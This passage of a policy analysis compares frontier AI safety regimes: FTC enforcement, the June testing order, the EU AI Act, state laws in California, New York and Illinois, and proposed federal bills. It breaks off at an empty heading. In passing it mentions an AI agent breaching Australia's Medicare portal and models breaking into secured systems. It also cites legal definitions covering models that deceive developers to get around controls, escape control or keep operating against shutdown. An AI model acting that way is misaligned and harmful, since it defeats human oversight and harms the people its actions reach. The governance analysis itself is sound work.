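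If the developer has hired an auditor, set up its team and held its board meeting, but one of its models still hacks into a bank, the FTC would have to show that the controls were not "robust", a word the accord leaves undefined. The company could produce months of paperwork in its defence, though the same paperwork might also help the agency. Tech Policy Press' *Three reasons the White House AI commitments are a game changer* argued that the 2023 promises would lead companies to produce extensive records of their tests, which the FTC could use as evidence.

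Even a successful case may not cost a company much at first. For a first offence of this kind, the FTC usually obtains an order to stop and can seek large penalties only if the company violates the order. In 2011, Facebook settled FTC charges that it had broken its privacy promises. It paid a $5 billion penalty in 2019, after the agency accused it of violating the resulting order. AI companies replace their models several times a year, so a penalty eight years later would come too late to affect the decision to release a particular model.

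Another problem is that deception law protects customers who relied on a claim, whereas most victims of a biological weapon would never have read the accord or bought anything from the developer. The FTC could still bring a case on behalf of misled customers, but the penalty would have little to do with the size of the catastrophe. The FTC Act also bans unfair practices that cause consumers substantial injury, even when no promise was broken. But the agency would have to show that the injury was likely, that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid it and that the practice's benefits didn't outweigh it, which is difficult for a disaster that has never happened.

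Besides promising less, a company can reduce its risk of an FTC case by publicly withdrawing a promise before it stops keeping it, because it then deceives nobody. A developer that never signed the accord has made no promise to break. The threat of an FTC case therefore mainly encourages companies to be honest about what they are doing and gives them little reason to do more.

On 30 September, the day after the signing, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Axios described the subject as AI safety and reported that the inquiry had been under way for weeks, so it can't have started from a breach of the accord, though the agency could use it to examine older promises. Opening an inquiry does not mean that anyone has broken the law. Its main value to the public may be that the FTC can compel companies to hand over documents,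 which no rating organisation or visiting evaluator can do.

It is unclear whether the FTC would sue. Ferguson told Congress in 2025 that the agency would wait for problems to occur before acting on AI, and the president wants the companies to police themselves. The Cato Institute, by contrast, fears that officials would need little justification to punish a company they disliked, because the accord sets no limits on what the government may do to enforce it.

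### Testing before release under the June order

The executive order of 2 June created a second voluntary arrangement, in which the government itself examines models. It works like this:

1. Officials develop a classified set of benchmarks for models' ability to attack computer systems.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses them to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
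3. A developer may ask whether its model is covered and, if so, give the government access for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The order deals only with cyber capabilities, so it does not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but is mediocre at hacking. It also rules out using this part of the order to create any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permit requirement for AI models.

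The White House discussed the resulting framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others on 4 August. Nolan reports that the companies present agreed to it and that the administration does not plan to publish it. Reports suggest it covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities that pose national security risks, but a person familiar with the briefing told her that officials had not clearly defined either condition. The administration wants to see models that are nearly ready for launch, and a mix of officials will review them.

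The accord appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This is a serious gap because the Chinese models that worry Washington most, from companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, are open-weight. Some open-weight developers are also unhappy about the exclusion. They fear that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved", so even a voluntary review can affect competition.

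More encouragingly, the model is reportedly supposed to stay in a high-security environment during the review, one that logs access and limits what employees can do with it. If this applies to the developer's own staff, as Nolan infers, the framework would restrict internal use of an unreleased model, at least for a month.

### Is the review really voluntary?

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls the framework a "de facto licensing regime". He has a point, although the order expressly rules out licensing. The law firm Ropes & Gray makes a milder version of the same point in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), describing the arrangement as voluntary in form but with "mandatory implications".

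Companies are under pressure to take part because of what the government can do to those that don't. In the summer of 2026, officials intervened twice over cyber fears, first with Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and then with OpenAI's GPT-5.6. An export control led Anthropic to withdraw its models in June. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) calls the interventions "improvised regulation" by an administration that publicly resists anything like a Food and Drug Administration for AI.

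Suppose a 30-day wait for review costs a developer $300 million, while having to withdraw a model after launch costs $1.5 billion. If the review reduces the chance of a forced withdrawal by more than 20 percentage points, the developer can expect to save money by volunteering the model for review, even if it thinks the review itself is worthless.

The informal system differs from licensing because a developer can still release a model without the government's permission, and might safely do so if the model is less dangerous. But in some ways it is worse than licensing for everyone involved. A well-designed licensing law sets out the standard applicants have to meet, gives the authority a deadline and lets rejected applicants appeal to a court. The June order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. If officials pressure a company to delay a launch, the company may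 not know what would satisfy them, and the public can't tell whether the officials were too strict or too lenient.

The government has a good reason to keep its benchmarks for hacking ability secret. If it published them, developers could train their models to do badly on them, and attackers might learn which techniques worry the NSA. That doesn't justify withholding the definition of a covered model, the review procedure or the way the government chooses the partners who get early access. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable federal rules, objected that a rulebook for protecting the public doesn't work if only the technology companies know what is in it. Representative Lori Trahan, who has co-sponsored a bill to put frontier AI under civilian oversight, said that such decision-making belongs in an agency "where it can be seen and questioned".

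## How laws turn company safety policies into duties

The June order and the September accord depend on companies agreeing to take part. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have instead passed laws that require large developers to do much of what the leading ones had already promised. In the findings of SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, legislators wrote that the major developers had voluntarily made safety frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all developers reported consistently enough to protect the public (enacted text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, 2025). New York's legislators later adopted almost the same wording.

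### Three steps

Suppose a developer promises not to release a model that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon until outside testers have tried and failed to extract the advice. A legislature can turn such a practice into law in three steps:

1. It requires every large developer to write and publish a safety framework. A company can then no longer escape criticism by publishing nothing, as several Seoul signatories did, but it can still leave this particular promise out.
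2. It punishes a developer that breaks its own framework. If the company releases the model although the testers succeeded, the authorities can take it to court without having to show, as the Federal Trade Commission would, that the promise misled customers.
3. It prescribes some of the content or an outside check. The law might name the dangers that a framework must cover, require an auditor, or set the level of risk at which a developer has to stop.

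California, New York and Illinois have taken the first two steps and part of the third. European law goes further by requiring developers to reduce risk regardless of what their frameworks contain.

### The European Union's AI Act and its Code of Practice

The AI Act of 2024 places special duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model has systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, although the developer can argue otherwise. Under Article 55, the developer must test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model against theft. These duties began on 2 August 2025. Developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

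Because the duties are so general, the European Commission, the EU's executive, had independent experts draft a Code of Practice, which was published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act. Under its safety chapter, signatories agree to write a safety framework, define measurable tiers of risk, explain which risks they accept and why, and proceed with a model only if its risks are acceptable by those criteria. They must also report on each model to the Commission's AI Office, normally by the time of release, and, with some exceptions, bring in independent evaluators.

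Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole Code, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta declined, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. It still has to comply with Article 55 and show the Commission by other means that it does. Companies had no duty to anyone under the Seoul commitments.

The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, require a developer to reduce a risk, and in serious cases restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the European market. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

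### California, New York and Illinois

SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. Most of its duties fall only on large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, only a handful of models exceed the computing threshold in 2026, with about 30 projected by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

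SB 53 requires a large developer in California to write, publish and follow a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside testing, the security of unreleased weights and the dangers of internal use. When it releases a model, the developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and how much outsiders took part. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it specifies. Before the law, outsiders could learn almost nothing about unreleased models. State officials now receive some information, but it is exempt from public records requests.

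New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, after negotiating with lawmakers to bring it closer to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Most of the duties are the same as California's, but Pozza, Scott and White identify two important differences in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, instead of California's 15 days, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services can make rules. The office may consider requiring more reporting and publication. It can therefore update the reporting duties without a new statute, which partly answers the complaint that laws are too slow for AI.

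The negotiations also weakened the act. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final text has no such ban. The amendment also cut the maximum fines by nine-tenths, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. A developer now risks at most $1 million for its first violation, where the earlier version allowed $10 million, and $3 million instead of $30 million for any later one.

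Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first American law to make large AI developers undergo third-party audits. From 2028, each developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents. Its signed report must describe any material departures from the law and assess the company's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

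These conditions are better than those in the White House accord. But the developer still picks and pays the auditor, and may forbid note-taking or require the auditor to read everything on its premises. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, even the attorney general can demand only a redacted version of the report.

The auditor also checks compliance with the act, which mostly means compliance with a framework the company wrote. Certification under Responsible Care had the same weakness. Such an audit can reveal that a company skipped a test it had promised to run, but the auditor has no mandate to say that the test was too easy.

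Employees can sometimes tell the authorities what auditors miss. California and Illinois protect staff who are responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents when they report a serious danger or a breach of the law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that New York's act has no such protection. California's SB 53 already requires anonymous internal reporting and monthly updates, although the firm presents this combination as an improvement on California's approach.

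### Finding enough auditors

Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify for the Illinois audits at first, because financial auditors may not understand frontier models and AI safety researchers may never have conducted a formal audit. California's governor signed two laws on 9 September 2026 that could help. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity, according to CIO Dive. Under SB 813, a state agency will designate auditors with proven expertise as "independent verification organizations".

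Neither the register nor the designation requires anyone to hire an auditor. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), provides that the act must not be read as requiring an audit, and the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the framework voluntary. An earlier version would have set up a state commission to publish minimum and advanced standards, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Developers still have a mild incentive to get an audit, because if someone sues them for harm, an audit that followed the identified standards counts as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

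The California agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish its criteria, the same day the audit duty begins in Illinois. Developers may therefore have to choose their first auditors before California has designated any. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that she expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit". A legislature that later wants compulsory audits will still be able to build on California's framework.

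### The laws side by side

| Law | Who is covered | Main requirements | Deadline for reporting incidents | Audit | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the Code of Practice | Developers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Test models, reduce systemic risk, secure the model; signatories also write a framework | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm | No yearly compliance audit; the Code calls for outside evaluators, with exceptions | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties August 2025; enforcement August 2026 |
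| California SB 53 | Models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only for developers with revenue over $500 million | Publish and follow a framework; publish risk summaries at release | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | None | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California, plus registration every two years | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | None | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | January 2027 |
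| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in California, plus yearly registration | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Every year, independent | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | January 2027; framework and audit January 2028 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | AI auditors | Criteria for designated auditors; a state register | None | Optional for developers | None for a developer that skips an audit | SB 813 January 2027; criteria due by January 2028 |

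In New York and Illinois, a large developer may not operate a frontier model without filing a registration statement, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. The statement covers matters such as ownership, addresses and contact details. Registration is a little like licensing, except that nobody has to judge whether the model is safe.

### What the developer still decides

All three state laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escape control. The definition specifies which dangers a framework has to address, but not how likely a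 disaster has to be before the developer must act.

Karnofsky's tripwire was a 10 percent chance of a malicious novice succeeding with the model's help. Another developer could set its threshold at 50 percent, and both could satisfy SB 53, which requires a large developer to describe how it defines "thresholds used by the large frontier developer". The developer also decides which safeguards are enough. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires companies to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, which could help the state reject an evasive framework, but a detailed framework with a 50 percent threshold would still pass.

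Signatories of the European Code choose their own risk tiers, but they have to justify them to the AI Office. If the Commission thinks a threshold is too lax, it can argue that the company is breaching its Article 55 duty to reduce systemic risk. Nobody has yet tested this argument in court. The Act does not quantify acceptable risk, so the Commission would have to defend its judgement against that of a company that knows the model better.

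### What counts as an incident

Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI had been looking for a standard to apply to its voluntary reporting. The state laws supply one, but it covers little. They define a "critical safety incident" as any of four events: someone gains access to a model's weights, leading to death or injury; a catastrophic risk causes actual harm; loss of control causes death or injury; or a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

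Under this definition, if a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of a frontier model, the developer would not have to report the theft until someone had been hurt, and by then the report would be of little use. The European Code treats the theft of weights as a serious incident in itself and gives signatories five days to report it.

The break-in at Australia's Medicare portal probably wouldn't have counted either. Nobody died or was injured, and according to the published account, the agent got past the portal's security without deceiving OpenAI. OpenAI knew about the breach for at least 29 days before telling Australia, which would have been too long under any of the three laws if the breach had counted. But the laws would have required OpenAI to report to American state officials, who may pass such reports on to other American authorities. They don't require anyone to warn the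 victim.

### A developer weakens its framework

Suppose that in March 2028, when all these laws apply, a large developer has the promise about outside testers in its framework. The testers take ten days to extract the dangerous advice from its new model. A rival is about to launch, so on 1 March the company changes the framework to require only a test by its own staff. The model passes that test, and the company releases it on 3 March. On 30 March the company publishes the new framework and explains that internal tests are faster and protect secrets better.

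In California, the attorney general could sue if the company had broken its own framework, either by releasing the model before changing the framework or by making the change without a board approval that the framework required. The attorney general could also sue if the company took more than 30 days to publish the change or made a materially false statement about the danger. In this case the company did none of those things. SB 53 requires a justification for the change but sets no standard for it, and the state has no power under the law to restore the old framework or stop the release.

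When it released the model, the company would still have to summarise its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators had been involved. An employee on the safety team could also go to the attorney general. But a developer has 30 days to publish a changed framework, so for most of March the public could be reading a promise that the company had already dropped. If the company pointed customers to the old version during that time, the state might call that misleading.

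New York could do much the same, and could impose a larger fine for a repeat offence. Its new office might by then have rules requiring companies to send it their frameworks, which would help officials notice the change. But the power to demand more information does not obviously include the power to overrule a company's choice of test.

In Illinois, the yearly auditor could determine whether the change came before the release and whether the managers in charge of safety had any say in it. This would help catch a backdated decision. But if the change did come first, the auditor could report, perhaps months after the model came out, that the company had complied with the law.

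In the EU, a signatory of the Code would have to send the AI Office its updated framework within five working days, with a note explaining what it had changed and why. The Commission could ask for the outside testers' results, run its own evaluation and, if it found a serious risk, require better safeguards or restrict the model. The company would still have a duty to reduce systemic risk, even if it had changed its framework in the proper order. But the Commission couldn't veto the release in advance, because the Act doesn't require its approval, and an investigation might take longer than the model stays on the market.

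Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, almost two months after SB 53 took effect. The law requires a company that drops such a promise to do so publicly and give its reasons.

### Would companies promise less?

If the state can punish a company only for breaking its own commitments, the company's lawyers will advise it to make weaker ones. A framework that says the developer "will" commission outside tests creates a legal risk, while one that says it "may" creates almost none. xAI weakened its wording in this way in August 2025, before SB 53 became law. Companies therefore weaken their frameworks even without a law, but a law gives them another reason to do so.

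The strength of this reason depends on the size of the fine. Suppose a developer thinks it has a 20 percent chance of someday having to break a strict promise. With a maximum fine of $1 million, making the promise would cost it at most $200,000 on average, which is trivial for a company of this size. With a maximum fine of $600 million, the average cost could reach $120 million, and the company would think hard before promising anything. A small fine does little to discourage strict promises or to make companies keep them. Raising fines without setting minimum standards could lead companies to promise less in their frameworks.

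The best reply to this objection is to make some content compulsory. The state laws make a start by listing ten subjects that a policy must cover. A company cannot leave out internal use or the security of its weights, but it can still cover a subject with a very modest plan. Requiring companies to justify each change publicly adds some pressure and gives critics explanations that companies rarely volunteered. The European approach answers the objection better, because promising less does not reduce a developer's duties under Article 55. The objection is a good one against laws that stop at the second step, but it applies much less to a law that sets its own minimum standard.

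### Fines and revenue

OpenAI's chief financial officer said the company's annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025 (Sherwood News, 2026). This table compares the maximum fines with that figure and with the revenue of the smallest company that counts as a large developer under the state laws.

| Maximum fine | Share of $20 billion | Share of $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million (the three states, first violation) | 0.005%, or about 26 minutes of revenue | 0.2% |
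| $3 million (New York and Illinois, later violations) | 0.015%, or about 79 minutes | 0.6% |
| $30 million (New York before the amendment, later violations) | 0.15%, or about 13 hours | 6% |
| 3% of turnover (EU) | $600 million, or about 11 days | At least 3% |

A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about $385 million a week. If releasing a model a week early raised that week's revenue by 1 percent, the company would gain more than the largest fine in any of the three states. In purely financial terms, it would do better to break the framework, even if it knew the state would catch it.

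Defenders of the state laws can reply that the maximum fine applies to each violation. A developer that ignored its framework, misled the public about it and failed to report the resulting accident could face three fines, and perhaps more if a court counted each release separately. A lawsuit would also do more damage than the fine, because it could expose internal documents, alarm customers and investors, and help victims who sue under other laws, since the acts leave those claims intact. For a company preparing to go public, an official finding that it broke its own safety rules could be very expensive.

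These replies are a good defense of the fines for lapses that would embarrass a company, such as a late report or a false statement. They are less convincing for a release worth billions, where the state would have to rely on a fear of bad publicity that companies had before the laws existed. The European fine is large enough to matter by itself, although 3 percent is the maximum and the Commission may impose much less.

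### Enforcement so far

The Commission sent out information requests in August 2026, the month its powers began. Such a request is an early step and does not imply that a company has broken the law. But it gives the company less control over the evidence, because the Commission can fine it just for giving incorrect or misleading answers. Companies that did not answer the Future of Life Institute's survey did not risk a fine.

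In the United States, only California's SB 53 could have led to a case by early December 2026, and no penalty under it appears to have become public. This is weak evidence that companies are complying, because outsiders cannot see the incident reports. The state's first anonymized report on them is due in January 2027, and it may contain very little because there are so few frontier developers and the law defines an incident so narrowly. That month, California's Department of Technology must also recommend whether to change the definitions of the models and developers that SB 53 covers, but it does not have to do the same for the definition of an incident.

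## Proposals for rules stricter than the companies' own

California's SB 53 lets developers decide how dangerous a model must be before they have to act. In September 2026, a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked Senate leaders for mandatory independent audits and a federal law under which the government, rather than AI companies, would set binding safety standards. Several proposals in Congress would do at least part of this, using different tools. Each tool works only if regulators know certain things about AI models, some of which are hard to find out.

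### Standards and licences

A binding safety standard can require precautions, such as protecting model weights from theft or cutting dangerous tests off from the internet. Inspectors can check these precautions without estimating the chance of a disaster. A standard can also set a limit on the risk itself.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July, shows how much such a limit depends on its wording. As introduced, the bill treats safeguards as adequate if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of doing $1,000 billion of damage, an expected loss of $10 billion. The model would pass if its expected benefits were $20 billion but fail if they were $5 billion. The limits for reactors and airliners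 don't loosen in this way when electricity or air travel becomes more valuable. The authority also has to estimate the benefits, and developers have an incentive to provide high estimates.

A standard that is too lax lets companies release dangerous models with the government's apparent approval, while one that is too strict deprives people of useful products. The authority may also demand a test that measures the wrong thing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the most important requirements in OpenAI's 2026 blueprint for a federal law, including evaluations of severe risks and third-party audits, rely on methods that do not yet exist. This is a good reason to require precautions first and add limits on risk once somebody can measure it.

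Licensing requires a developer to show that its model is safe enough, rather than requiring an authority to show that the model is dangerous before halting it. When the evidence is poor, as it usually is with frontier models, who bears the burden of proof can decide the outcome.

In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Markus Anderljung and 23 colleagues, some of them at OpenAI, discussed licensing as one way to enforce safety standards, suitable only for the most dangerous AI activities. In 2025, Republican senator Josh Hawley and Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal proposed something similar. Biometric Update reports in *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* that their bill would require developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to submit them to the Department of Energy for testing before release, or pay steep daily fines. The latest such proposal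 is Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, announced on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service.

A licensing authority needs enough staff to decide on time, and the law has to set out what happens if it misses the deadline. Under the American AI Security Act, introduced in November by Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler, the National Security Agency would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension. The developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before release. But if the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. An understaffed agency would then let dangerous models through, whereas under a strict licence, which bars release without approval, it would hold back harmless ones.

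### Who would do the testing

Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed in *Regulatory Markets* (2023) that governments license private regulators. Governments would specify the results they wanted, companies would have to buy oversight from a licensed regulator, and the regulators would compete to develop better methods.

The July version of FRONTIER applies much the same idea to "very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The private regulators are called independent verification organisations. The system would work like this:

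1. An organisation applies to the Commerce Department with a plan that describes its tests, how it would get developers to correct problems and how it would keep its methods up to date.
2. An under secretary grants a licence only after finding that the organisation is independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate.
3. The organisation assesses whether a developer's framework, governance and safeguards are good enough.
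4. If models it has verified turn out to fall short, it loses its licence, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had ignored adequate advice.

Unlike the yearly auditor in Illinois, a verification organisation could tell the developer that its test was too easy.

The threat of losing a licence gives the organisation a reason to report problems, but it is a weak deterrent against carelessness about rare disasters. Suppose an organisation approves 20 models, each with an independent 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. There is an 82 percent chance that none of them will cause one. The under secretary would therefore have to examine how the organisation works rather than wait for its mistakes to show.

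Evaluators' independence is another difficulty. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some evaluators have been criticised for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about catastrophic risks from AI. Critics may suspect these evaluators of being too strict, and those who depend on developers' fees of being too lenient. The July text would require verification organisations to report their funding sources and check their leaders and staff for ties to the industry. Experts in the field are so few that a rule excluding everyone with such ties might leave hardly anyone to do the work.

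Government evaluators have no clients to please, and they can hold security clearances. Gottheimer says outside testing organisations lack both these clearances and the capacity to replace government reviews. But the government has to compete with AI companies to recruit evaluators from a small pool of experts.

Finding a danger helps only if someone acts on it. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who used to lead responsible AI strategy at Meta, says outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools" (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026). For instance, testers could report to an official who can stop the model.

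### Orders to stop

An authority can halt a model sensibly only if it knows which model is dangerous, where it is running and who depends on it, and if the developer is able to stop it. The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), introduced on 23 July by Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require covered companies to keep that ability. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), companies would report covered incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, and the department could then order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting other officials.

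A company that defied an emergency order could be fined $20 million a day. That is more than a third of the daily revenue of a company that takes in $20 billion a year, and far more than the $1 million that California can demand for a violation.

FRONTIER would similarly let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

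An official who acts on a false alarm may shut down software that a hospital relies on. But an AI agent can do its damage in hours, so an official who waits too long won't prevent any of it. A good law would let officials take less drastic steps, such as cutting a model's internet access while investigators work.

### Limits on how fast AI improves

Some proposals would slow AI development itself. They mostly concern recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more capable AI systems with little human involvement. The worry is that people might lose track of what the models can do.

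An authority can limit capabilities, inputs or time. To limit capabilities, it needs a trustworthy measure of them, and the quick objections to OpenAI's perplexity proposal showed how hard it is to agree on one. Computing power is easier to measure, but a fixed amount produces more progress as methods improve. Suppose a regulator caps the computing power that a company may devote to AI agents doing research, and each year better methods double what a unit of computing power can achieve. After two years, the company would do four times as much research under the same cap.

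Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Amodei's essay of 30 November suggested companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. If a company that builds a new model every four months with the help of the previous one stopped all work on the successor during a 90-day wait, each generation would take about seven months. It would then build three or four new models in two years instead of six. The delay would be shorter if the company carried on with older models in the meantime. The authority enforcing the wait would also need people or monitoring inside the company, because outsiders can't see which model is doing the research.

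A limit that is too loose only adds paperwork, but an overly strict one could delay AI safety research, since companies also use their models to find flaws in other models.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists, according to Crowell & Moring. The bill's criteria for superintelligence include accelerating AI research, getting into secured systems without authorisation and continuing to operate when a human tries to shut the AI down. Companies already use models to speed up research, and some models have broken into secured systems, so a regulator would have to decide how much of each ability counts.

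### Five federal proposals compared

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of the proposals. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act, from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, the strongest proposal. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and hold models to government standards. Under the bill, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could require companies to state and follow "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing frontier models. It could also require "meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated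 AI research. Senator Mark Warner has proposed a different bill with the same name.

Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposal is the most sweeping. A company worth $1 billion or more would need a charter approved by Congress to operate, while a new federal authority would approve charters for smaller companies, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). All companies would have to renew their charters after ten years. The plan also covers competition, copyright and labour. For instance, a company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems but not both, and a union representative would sit on its board.

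In the table, a dash marks a point on which neither Hashim and colleagues nor Broadband Breakfast mention a specific rule.

| Proposal | Who tests | Who can block a release | Internal use | Liability | Stricter state laws | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce Secretary | Tests before internal deployment | Developers liable for unintended actions of their models against third parties | Allowed | Emergency orders almost at once; most other measures after 18 months |
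| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Commerce Department, by refusing approval | — | — | Allowed | — |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | Commerce Department | In the July version, frameworks and emergency orders cover it | — | Allowed | In the July version, first rules after 180 days and frameworks after a year |
| AI Kill Switch Act | No testing before release | Nobody in advance; Homeland Security can order a shutdown after an incident | Only systems offered to others | Fines of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order | — | Rules due after 90 days |
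| National AI Charter Act (framework) | Government facilities; officials and certified nonprofits for systems in use | Federal authorities, for high-risk systems | — | Legal duty to prevent systemic risks and public harm | Allowed | No bill text yet |

MONITOR and SAFE would both require checks on models before release. MONITOR would require approval for each covered model, while SAFE would set standards and let the Commerce Secretary block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous. If SAFE's standards were clear, developers would have a better idea of what they had to do to release a model. MONITOR would better protect the public from a danger that nobody had thought to include in a standard, provided officials were willing to refuse approval without a standard to cite.

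FRONTIER is the least prescriptive of the three. Hashim and colleagues note that it contains no binding federal safety standards, although the July text lets the under secretary set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan reworked the bill in November to add more incident reporting and requirements to disclose and audit recursive self-improvement.

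Jayapal's plan seems the hardest to run. Members of Congress would have to vote on individual companies, which invites lobbying and favouritism, and they would grant a ten-year charter knowing little about the models the company might build in year six. Most of the safety benefit would therefore come from the separate approval of high-risk systems. The framework also does not yet define "AI company", so a bank that trains its own models can't tell whether it would need a charter.

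### A floor or a ceiling for the states

A federal law on AI could set either a ceiling or a floor for how strict state rules can be. Suppose Congress required developers to report incidents within 15 days. If this were a ceiling, New York could no longer enforce its 72-hour deadline. A floor would let New York keep that deadline and would apply the 15-day one in states without a law.

The original FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It grew out of a June draft called the Great American AI Act, which would have overridden state rules for three years. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called that draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought its sweeping preemption made it harmful on balance. Trahan's revised FRONTIER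 Act would override only weaker state laws, and SAFE and MONITOR would also leave stronger ones in place.

Companies reasonably object that, under a federal floor, a developer could have to satisfy a federal agency and 50 states, and that more reports do not always mean more safety. Lieu asked industry in November whether it wanted the federal government to regulate or "50 states to do it", but he said he would reject a federal ceiling. The large developers covered by these laws can afford some duplication, and state laws are a useful backup if federal officials decide not to enforce federal law.

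Anthropic has moved towards supporting federal limits on state AI laws. In June, it wrote that states should keep full authority to legislate unless there was a strong federal law. By October, it was privately showing lawmakers a draft bill that would override certain state laws, including some of California's, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The draft is consistent with Anthropic's June position only if it counts as a "strong" law. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI found it fairly reasonable but weaker than FRONTIER in important ways.

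### Testing the bills on the Hugging Face breach

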